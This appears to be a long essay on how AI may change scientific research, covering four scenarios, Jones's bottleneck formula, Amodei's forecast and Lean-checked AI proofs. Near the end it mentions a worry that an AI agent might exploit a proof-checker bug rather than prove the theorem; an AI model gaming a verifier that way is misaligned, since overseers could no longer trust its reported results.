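# How AI may change scientific research: faster discovery, routine help, slower progress, or the end of human research

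## The four scenarios and the steps of research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in most kinds of scientific research, from reading the literature to running laboratory robots, but people disagree about how much it will change science. In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof is correct. In biology, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the rate at which laboratories solve protein structures by experiment hardly changed between 2017 and early 2024, although the AI program AlphaFold made hundreds of thousands of predicted structures freely available in 2021.

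Predictions about how AI will change research fall into four broad scenarios. In the routine-tool scenario, AI takes over many research tasks while people still choose, direct and judge the work. In the acceleration scenario, AI multiplies the rate of scientific progress, for instance by fitting a century's advances into a decade. In the slowdown scenario, AI raises the number of papers and other results while progress stalls or falls. In the end-of-human-research scenario, people stop doing research, whether or not machines continue it.

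### Earlier machines for discovery

Attempts to automate discovery are almost as old as AI. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan started in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data by applying chemists' rules of thumb. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new rules from data (Manyika 2026, *Introductory Notes*).

In the 1970s and 1980s, Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues built BACON, which searched tables of measurements for laws. It tried ratios and products of the measured quantities until one came out constant. Given each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the length of its year, P, such a search finds that D³/P² is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. (If Earth's D and P are both set to 1, Jupiter's are 5.2 and 11.9, and D³/P² is about 1 for both planets.) People had chosen what to measure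 and supplied the numbers. As Jedlička (2026) points out in *Quo Vadis?*, people also wrote every rule that programs of this type followed.

The robot scientists of the 2000s collected their own data. Adam, which Ross King's group described in 2004 and 2009, studied yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to find new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery. King traces today's closed-loop laboratories to Eve. In these laboratories, software chooses, runs and interprets experiments, then picks the next one.

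By then the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had imagined a world without human research. His short story "Catching crumbs from the table", which *Nature* printed in 2000, is written as a journal editorial. The journal has received no original research for 25 years because "metahumans" with enhanced minds make all the discoveries. Discovery is thriving, but human scientists spend their careers interpreting what the metahumans have made.

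### AI agents and proof assistants

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, largely on its own, whereas an AI assistant answers a request and waits for the next one. An agent takes a goal, splits it into smaller tasks, searches the literature, writes and runs code, inspects the results and changes its plan when something fails. Developers often combine several agents. In Google's Co-Scientist, for example, a group of agents proposes, debates and ranks biomedical hypotheses.

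A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but allow a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would pass. So even when Lean checks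 the proof, a person still has to read the statement.

### The research loop in the search for an antibiotic

Research is a loop. Scientists read, form hypotheses, design and run tests, analyse and check the results, and publish them, which changes what people read and try next. DeBardeleben (2026) describes a similar loop in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* and asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all the computer work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Suppose a team wants a new antibiotic against a resistant bacterium.

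The team starts by reading. An AI system can go through every paper on the bacterium and list the proteins the bacterium seems to need to survive. The list omits anything nobody has measured, and most of the failed experiments that laboratories never wrote up.

The next step is to form hypotheses. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so a hypothesis here has the form "a molecule of this shape will block that protein and kill the cell". AI systems can produce thousands of these. Predicted protein structures help because they show the pocket that the molecule has to fit. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that they have already helped researchers choose targets in infectious disease. Google's researchers tried Co-Scientist on antimicrobial resistance and other problems, then ran laboratory tests on proposals that experts had selected.

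That choice is part of designing the tests, the step at which the number of candidates falls quickly. DeBardeleben describes an imaginary search for a heat-proof material that can survive an extreme environment: agents generate ten thousand candidates, simulations cut these to forty, the programme picks six to make, and the instrument schedule has room for two. An antibiotic search narrows in the same way. AI can simulate and rank the candidates and write the protocol, but a laboratory has to grant the bench time and a safety committee has to approve growing the bacterium.

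Then a person or a robot runs the test. In drug discovery, a single experiment may try hundreds or thousands of compounds against one target, so automation helps a great deal, but it does little to make bacteria grow or infected mice recover faster. Hill and Stein put the work before human trials at three to six years for a typical drug, and the full process from early discovery to market at about 10 to 15 years.

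AI is well suited to analysis. It can fit growth curves overnight and compare rival explanations for why a compound works in one dish and fails in the next. But it cannot work out by reasoning alone whether the incubator was at the right temperature if no sensor recorded it.

To check the result, the team can have other AI models review the data and the argument. DeBardeleben warns that models with similar training data may make the same error, so repeating the study in another laboratory with a fresh sample is a better check than a second model's approval. Finally, AI can draft the paper and the application to the regulator, but the journal and the regulator still have to accept them, and somebody must answer for the decision if patients are harmed.

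DeBardeleben raises the objection that choosing and checking are also reasoning, so better AI should make them easy along with everything else. The reply is that some things lie outside reasoning. A model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority has to come from an institution. The argument about measurement seems stronger. Better models may reduce how many measurements a project needs, but the number needed for an antibiotic will not reach zero soon. The argument about authority rests on law and custom, which people can change, and a regulator could in principle decide to accept an AI's conclusion.

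Most of this does not apply to pure mathematics, because the problem, the candidate proofs and the decisive check can all be handled on a computer. This largely explains why the Riemann hypothesis was resolved while laboratories solved protein structures at their old pace.

### Output, progress and human research

Whether science is speeding up depends on how it is measured. Research output is whatever can be counted directly, such as papers, proofs and candidate molecules. Scientific progress is growth in reliable knowledge and in what people can explain, predict or do with it. Human research is inquiry in which people do a substantial part of the discovering. Any of these can rise while another falls, as four hypothetical years at the antibiotic laboratory illustrate.

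| Year | Candidates proposed | Laboratory tests | Molecules that work | Who chooses and interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 2 | Ten researchers |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20 | 1 | Ten researchers, from an AI ranking |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 | Software |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 2 | Ten researchers |

In year 2 the laboratory buys an AI system, and output rises a hundredfold. But the top-ranked candidates all rest on the same mistaken idea about the target, so the twenty tests find only one working molecule, down from two the year before, and progress falls. In year 3 a closed-loop laboratory takes over, and progress is ten times what it was in year 2, but the ten researchers no longer discover anything. Then the money for the robots runs out. In year 4 human research resumes, and output drops to 30 candidates.

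Real counts can mislead in a similar way. The Protein Data Bank, the world archive of experimental structures, received 14,573 entries in 2021 and 19,322 in 2024, according to wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025), and a record 20,974 in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. This rise may not mean that the field is speeding up, because teams sometimes deposit dozens of near-identical structures on one day. Hill and Stein keep only one from each such batch, which removes more than a quarter of all entries, and on their count the pace hardly changed. Their series stops in early 2024, so it cannot rule out a later rise. RCSB PDB credits the 2025 record to better microscopes and faster crystallography as well as to AI.

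The word "substantial" in the definition of human research leaves room for argument. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the Riemann proof, spent months guiding the AI model Claude towards it. OpenAI got most of the mathematical results it released in October 2026 from a single prompt each, according to magazine coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge's work plausibly counts as human research, while typing one prompt barely counts, if at all.

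### What each scenario predicts

Some mathematicians already work as the routine-tool scenario describes. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how to use AI and Lean to verify and improve one's own papers, with instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model. The mathematician still decides what the paper is about. In a laboratory, the scientist would arrive in the morning to find yesterday's data analysed and a list of suggested experiments, and would spend the day choosing among them and investigating readings the software could not explain. DeBardeleben expects expertise to shift in this way, from routine coding and analysis to instruments, experimental design and anomalies. The scenario would be in doubt if the scientist's choices stopped mattering, for example if agents working alone regularly produced results as good as those of agents under expert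 direction. OpenAI's single-prompt results are a first sign of that in mathematics.

King argues for acceleration, saying that AI is the only feasible way to make science productive enough for problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and that thousands of AI scientists could work together on a single problem. King also reports that progress is ahead of schedule on the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, but King has spent decades building such systems and is not a neutral judge. Manyika reports that Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes current types of model, at sufficient scale, will master the causal mechanisms of biology by observing enough data. In this scenario, a biologist might commission a round of experiments before lunch, have the results the same evening, and accumulate more solid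 findings than there is time to follow up. The scenario would look less likely if AI did most of the reading, coding and analysis for several years while new medicines and confirmed explanations still arrived at the old rate, however many papers were published.

The slowdown scenario starts from that flood. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians respond to calls to translate all of mathematics into formal code as quickly as possible. They like the aim and are broadly optimistic about AI, but they think a badly run effort would more likely than not do "lasting damage". Their warning concerns one project in one discipline, while DeBardeleben argues more broadly that easily produced material can overwhelm peer review and funding bodies, and that a laboratory could use millions of hours of agent time and make little progress. Scientists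 then spend their days refereeing manuscripts that took minutes to write and chasing claims that turn out to be wrong. The scenario would look mistaken if the number of papers doubled and the share that other laboratories could reproduce held steady.

Buzzard experienced something like the end of human research on a small scale in September 2026. He had been translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean when Anthropic announced that one of its models had finished the job by another route. The resulting post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), congratulates the company. Human mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model had overtaken a person at translation and checking, which fall short of discovery. After the Riemann proof, the commentator Romero (2026) went further in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writing that "mathematicians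 witness a field die". That is premature for 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper, and mathematicians now have to work out what its ideas are. Still, if explaining machine results were all that remained, mathematicians would be in the position of Chiang's scientists.

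Human research could end in two ways. In the first, machines continue to make discoveries. A former researcher might spend the day reading and teaching what the machines have found, and medicine would keep improving. If people in some fields kept supplying the decisive ideas year after year, even with access to the best AI systems, that would be evidence against this case. In the second, discovery stops, perhaps because people give up research and nobody sets the machines to work on open questions. Teachers would still have the old textbooks but nothing new to add to them. A steady supply of new, confirmed findings, whether from people or machines, would be evidence against this case.

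## Why bottlenecks limit what faster thinking can do

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known case for the acceleration scenario is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to run.

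The forecast rests on Amodei's estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is an example. Amodei thinks a shortage of talent holds such discoveries back, because the same few people often make several of them and many are made later than they could have been. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s as part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. If hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made, and most do not depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

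This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Scientists who make several major discoveries may have better laboratories and more money as well as better ideas, and a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have had to wait for another tool. Amodei also has an interest in the answer. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, point out that the heads of AI companies raise money more easily when investors expect fast progress.

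Still, Amodei thinks there are limits to what intelligence can do. The essay uses the economic idea of marginal return, which is what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei lists five factors that could limit the returns to intelligence in the same way: the speed of the outside world (cells grow at their own pace), a lack of data, unpredictability (some systems are chaotic), the need for consent from people and institutions, and the laws of physics. Because of these limits, Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up but doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, since some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

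### Research as an average of its tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) turns Amodei's question into a formula. He treats research as a large set of tasks and asks how their outputs combine into progress.

How much a bottleneck limits research depends on which average is used to combine the output of different tasks. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and a laboratory produces 100 units of output on one and 1 unit on the other. The ordinary average is 50.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 10. The harmonic mean, which averages the time each unit takes, is about 2. Raising the 100 to a billion hardly changes the harmonic mean, but raising the 1 to 2 nearly doubles it.

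A single expression, the generalised mean, covers all of these averages. Jones writes:

Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival from a disease, and Ż is the speed at which it improves. The output on task j is r(j), and the integral adds up all the tasks, whose total weight is 1. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ describes whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines which type of average is used. It is 1 for the ordinary average, 0 for the geometric mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the speed of progress comes to depend only on the weakest task. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so no amount of success at some tasks can make up for total failure at another.

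In the model, people can do every task and machines can do a fraction of them, called the automation share γ. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, and a laboratory uses one only where it gets more done per dollar than a person would. The index M is machines' average productivity at the tasks they do. This average, too, is weighted towards the tasks where machines are less productive. If θ is −1 and machines have productivity 1 at half their tasks and 100 at the rest, M is only 3.3.

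The laboratory then divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible, with a fraction s going to machines. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones sets s at one third, while noting that this third includes buildings and materials that AI cannot replace. A small improvement in machine productivity speeds up progress by s times that improvement, so if machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by about a third of 1%.

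For large changes, suppose that machine productivity rises λ-fold and that people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they did before. Then progress speeds up by this multiple:

[λ^(−b) · s · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

The bracket measures how much the remaining tasks hold research back, and it equals 1 before anything changes. The left-hand term represents the work done by machines, and it grows as they take on more tasks and shrinks as they get better. The right-hand term represents the work done by people, and only a fall in ρ can reduce it.

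### What infinite intelligence would buy

The formula is easy to follow when θ = −1, which makes b one half. The tasks then behave like stages that each take time, and when the budget is divided optimally, each task's share of the spending equals its share of the total delay. Machines receive a third of the spending, so they account for a third of the delay.

If every machine became infinitely productive while people kept all their tasks, the machines' third of the delay would vanish, and research would run 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory would also no longer need to spend anything on machines, so it could put 1.5 times as much money into the human tasks. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 2.25, the most that perfect machines can achieve in this case.

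AI is only one kind of machine, though. If it does half of the machine tasks and other machines, such as telescopes and reactors, do not improve, even perfect AI removes only a sixth of the delay and frees a sixth of the budget. Together, these gains give a speed-up of (6/5)², or 1.44 times.

The multiples become large only when AI also takes over work that people do now. When machines are perfect, the formula reduces to 1/[ρ(1 − s)]². If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and progress can speed up at most 4 times. If it takes over 90%, the maximum is 225 times. For a tenfold speed-up, ρ(1 − s), which here equals 2ρ/3, must be no more than 1/√10, or 0.316, so AI has to take over at least 53% of human tasks.

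The table shows these ceilings for θ = −1 and s = 1/3. The last column adds the assumption, also from Jones, that machines start with half of all research tasks.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up | Rise in machine productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 times | Impossible |
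| 60% | 14 times | About 116-fold |
| 80% | 56 times | About 11-fold |
| 90% | 225 times | About 6-fold |
| 100% | No limit | About 4-fold |

If AI does 80% of what people do now, machines about eleven times as productive as today's are enough for the tenfold speed-up, whereas at 50% no level of productivity would be enough. Automating everything with machines no better than today's gives a speed-up of just 2.25 times, because the new machines would be cheaper than people, but not dramatically cheaper.

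Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years is also a tenfold speed-up, so he and Jones may disagree less than they seem to. Amodei imagines AI doing or directing nearly everything that biologists do, and if it does more than half of their tasks, Jones's formula allows that speed-up. Their disagreement is then about how much of the work an AI without a body can do. An AI that tells a technician which experiment to run automates the choice of experiment, but the technician still has to run it.

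The formula may overstate how much faster research would go. It measures progress per dollar, and part of each gain comes from moving money to the remaining tasks, which saves time only if extra people speed those tasks up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding staff to a late project also adds a lot of communication. Extra technicians also can't make infected mice recover sooner. When a project consists mostly of waiting, perfect machines would bring it closer to 1.5 times its old speed than to 2.25 times.

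### Amdahl's law and the evidence for strong bottlenecks

The figure of 1.5 also follows from Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers. If a fraction p of a program can run on N processors at once and the rest has to run in sequence, the whole program speeds up by

1/[(1 − p) + p/N]

If a share p of a program's running time can be split among processors, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p) no matter how many processors are added. The limit is 1.5 when p is one third and 10 when p is 90%. The overall speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the part that can be split and the part that can't, so the exponent θ is −1.

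John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs rather than just running the old job faster. A laboratory with plentiful AI could likewise run ten antibiotic projects side by side, each almost as slow as before. Amodei's argument relies on this kind of parallel work. It can greatly increase the number of discoveries per year where projects are independent and there is enough equipment, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* predicts larger gains in routine problems than in exploring new ones.

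Amdahl's law describes computers, so it cannot establish the value of θ in a biology laboratory. Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They compared each team's impact with its members' individual records and looked for the type of average that best linked the two. θ appeared to be below zero in every field, and in the median field it was about −1. A team with one star and one weak member tends to perform much closer to the weak member's level than to the star's.

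This estimate could mislead about AI because it comes from differences among people. Jones acknowledges this but holds that the same principles apply to machines, which may not be true. A star scientist has limited hours and cannot always redo a weak colleague's part, whereas an AI system might do both parts, making the bottleneck milder than estimated. Physical steps could make it more severe, since a team can publish with a mediocre co-author but cannot test a drug without patients. The calculation also extrapolates from finite differences among scientists to infinite productivity.

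The exact value of θ matters a lot. If θ is −0.5, machines that were perfect at the tasks machines do today would give a 3.4-fold speed-up, and AI would need to take over only about 30% of human tasks for a tenfold speed-up. If θ is −2, the figures are 1.8-fold and about 68%. The claim that AI must do "about half" of human work is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of θ, but at all of these values, the speed-up from AI that excels at only some tasks is limited.

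History gives some independent evidence that bottlenecks limit the gains from faster thinking. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the San Francisco Federal Reserve, notes that over 50 years the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while average productivity in the economy has roughly tripled. Economists can now fit a statistical model to a million observations in seconds, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet their understanding of economies does not seem to advance ten times as fast, though Jones admits that nobody has a good measure of such understanding. These examples also involve machines that do one narrow thing extremely well, so they are better evidence about narrow AI than about a system that can do most of a researcher's job.

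Tests of AI can hide the same problem. An exam score is an ordinary average, so an AI system that gets 98% looks nearly perfect. But if the task is to design a rocket, errors in the remaining 2% may destroy the rocket. Jones suggests breaking real projects into tasks, measuring AI and people on each, and then varying the quality of the work at each step to see how much the final result changes. This would estimate θ directly from machines.

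### Why a first burst may fade

All these multiples apply just after AI improves. Later progress depends on φ, because each discovery changes how hard the next one is. If researchers find the easy ideas first, a burst of progress uses them up sooner.

There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, at least within established lines of work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the best-known estimate, made by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020, that keeping up Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The overall pace held up because the workforce grew.

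To see how quickly a burst might fade, take φ = −2, a value that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti draw from Bloom's study and apply to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Suppose that some outcome improves by 2% a year. Research effort must then grow by 6% a year to maintain that rate. Now suppose AI makes all research ten times as productive, once, and then stops improving. Growth jumps to 20% a year, but falls to about 10% after two years and 4% after ten, and eventually returns to 2%. The outcome stays about 2.15 times as high as it would have been without AI, a lasting gain equal to almost 40 years of ordinary progress.

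AI could keep growth from fading by continuing to improve. In this example, growth would stay at 20% if effective research effort grew by 60% a year. *From AGI to ASI* argues that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers could easily outweigh the rising difficulty. That seems right for the early years, but it is less certain that research effort can keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks in AI research itself.

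### Weak links across the economy

Faster research does not by itself make the economy grow faster. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to everything people produce, calling the slowest tasks "weak links". They use σ instead of θ to measure how easily one task can substitute for another. Since θ = 1 − 1/σ, a σ of 0.5 corresponds to a θ of −1. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter than in most of Benjamin Jones's examples.

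If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction s of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)). Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2% with σ = 0.5 and by less with σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at all human cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output rises by half with σ = 0.5 and by just under a fifth with σ = 0.3.

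That 1.5 for an economy compares with 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) for a laboratory with the same bottlenecks. The laboratory gets the second factor of 1.5 by using the money it saves on machines to hire more people from elsewhere, which an economy as a whole cannot do.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. This figure depends on an unusual method, which was to ask ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in which years. It also depends on σ, and falls to 57% when σ = 0.1. Either way, most of the growth came from machines taking over new tasks, and Benjamin Jones's formula implies the same for research.

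In the paper's two simulations of future growth, automation speeds up the search for ideas, and new ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy will have infinite income, so this result mainly indicates that nothing in the model limits growth once every essential task is automated. If people must always do even a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which they get better at those tasks.

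Benjamin Jones calls the combination of slow steps within research and slow sectors outside it a "double bottleneck". This combination makes a tenfold jump in living standards less likely than a tenfold jump in one science. But a much smaller acceleration would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as people today.

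### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

These models show that the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, but they give little detail about which tasks will remain. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice would stay scarce.

A laboratory has to select which questions its AI agents should spend computing time on, and then which of their proposals should get time on an instrument. DeBardeleben describes a study by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system combined scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts but getting no farther from its starting point. At some stage, an experiment or a fresh start is more useful than another round. DeBardeleben also recommends reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn the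 assumptions behind the whole programme, because scoring proposals one at a time will not reveal a mistake they all share.

Physical access includes taking the measurement and the work around it, such as sample preparation, safety reviews and calibration. Closed-loop laboratories ease this bottleneck where samples and procedures are standard. They help much less with field expeditions or telescope observations, and some events happen only once, so researchers cannot repeat the measurement.

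Validation means working out what the evidence supports. A model may produce in seconds an explanation that takes weeks of measurements to support, and a reviewer needs to trace each conclusion back to its data. Institutional choice comes last, when somebody decides whether to act on a result, spend more on it or accept a risk. The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in the 1960s that choosing between good projects depends on values as well as technical merit. When an AI ranks projects, whoever wrote the ranking rule has already made those value judgments.

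Physical access looks like the most durable of the four bottlenecks, since better AI should ease much of selection and validation, and people can change the rules about who decides. In Jones's model, limited physical access would mean that human tasks that need hands and machine tasks that AI does not perform both continue to slow research. Pure mathematics has almost no physical steps, so it escapes most of these limits.

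### Could AI reorganise research around the bottlenecks?

The main objection to this argument is that it treats research as a fixed list of tasks. A capable AI would look for ways to work without the slow steps instead of waiting for people to finish them. Amodei argues in the essay that intelligence is heavily constrained at first but gets around the constraints over time. An AI might develop a cell test that replaces an animal test, build the instrument that collects the missing data, or find drugs that work so well that a small trial is enough to prove it.

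*Inventing modern invention* (2024) describes an earlier shift in American innovation that changed how inventors divided their work and led to far more teamwork and novelty. As knowledge grows, inventors have more things to combine but also more to search through and learn, and teams helped them cope. AI could help in a similar way, because one system can draw on many specialities at once. Agrawal and colleagues likewise expect the benefits to depend on retraining scientists and redesigning how they work. They model scientific productivity as the product of productivity at four stages, which are forming questions, forming ideas, designing and testing. A tenfold gain at any one stage is therefore a tenfold gain overall, with no ceiling of 2.25. The estimated gain thus depends heavily on how a modeller chooses to combine the stages.

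Jones's formula can account for part of the objection. Making a task unnecessary has the same effect as automating it perfectly, since either way people no longer spend time on it. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, which allows at most a fourfold speed-up. If a new method then makes another half of the original tasks unnecessary, people keep only a quarter of them, and the maximum speed-up rises to 36-fold. So reorganisation could overcome the bottlenecks without contradicting the formula, if it eliminates enough tasks.

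Finding a way around a slow step is itself a research project with slow steps. Before a test on cells can replace a test on animals, researchers have to show that it predicts what happens in animals and people, which means running the old tests alongside the new one. A bigger particle accelerator takes years to build, however quickly AI designs it. New tools also create new work. In a discussion that Jones cites, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the important work there.

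Past experience also counts against a sudden escape from bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that handing new tasks to machines produced most of businesses' productivity growth over seven decades, but growth did not accelerate. A defender of Amodei can reply that AI may be able to redesign the work, which none of those machines could do. This difference is the best reason to doubt that the past is a reliable guide. On balance, this reply is more convincing over decades than over the 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast, and for standard laboratory work than for fields that must wait for rare events or very large instruments.

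Research budgets may eventually help show whether AI is overcoming the bottlenecks. In Jones's model, if AI only gets better at the tasks machines already do, the share of spending on machines falls, because those tasks need less money and the rest goes to human work. If AI keeps taking over human tasks at roughly its present cost advantage, that share rises. A long fall in the share of research money that goes to people, together with faster confirmed progress in fields that depend on experiments, would be a sign that AI was overcoming the bottlenecks.

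## Proofs: research that runs entirely inside a computer

Pure mathematics involves almost no physical steps, so an AI system can use the result of one attempt to shape the next within minutes. In 2025, AI systems mostly helped mathematicians with parts of proofs. By late 2026, they were producing most or all of the proof for problems that had been open for decades.

### How an AI system finds and checks a proof

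OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) details one very large search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether they allow a fluid's speed to become infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The search began with the official problem statement, which has four versions, A to D. A proof of A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, and a proof of C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI's researchers gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others, so the researchers did not have to guess the answer in advance.

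Many attempts then ran in parallel. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The researchers also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

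A single error can invalidate a long proof, so the attempts need criticism. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. Some agents can look for flaws in what others have written. DeBardeleben describes such a debate-and-critique loop in URSA, a research system at Los Alamos. OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to pick out the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to other groups. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, by which time they had sent 2.7 million messages about this problem alone.

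Agents can all miss the same mistake, so the next step is to translate the argument into Lean. To prove on paper that two even numbers add up to an even number, it is enough to write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). In Lean, the author also has to state that a and b are whole numbers, use a precise definition of "even" and cite the rule that allows the 2 to come outside the brackets. If a step does not follow, Lean returns an error message and the AI tries again. For Navier–Stokes, translation and checking took another 17 hours. Agents can also use Lean during the search, which lets them drop a wrong idea early. Avigad and colleagues expect this to become a normal way of doing mathematics.

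### What a checked proof guarantees

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof is valid. If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the assumptions in the code. People still have to check what those assumptions are.

For the Riemann proof, that took about a day. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can declare a new axiom, and a proof that takes its own conclusion as an axiom would still compile. The Lean and Mathlib communities then used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, where experts had already vetted the wording.

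The kernel can have bugs too. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), AI agents have become very good at finding them. Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), its creator also describes the worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

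One of the independent kernels checked the whole Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. A person who spent five seconds on each of its 17 million lines, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 12 years to finish.

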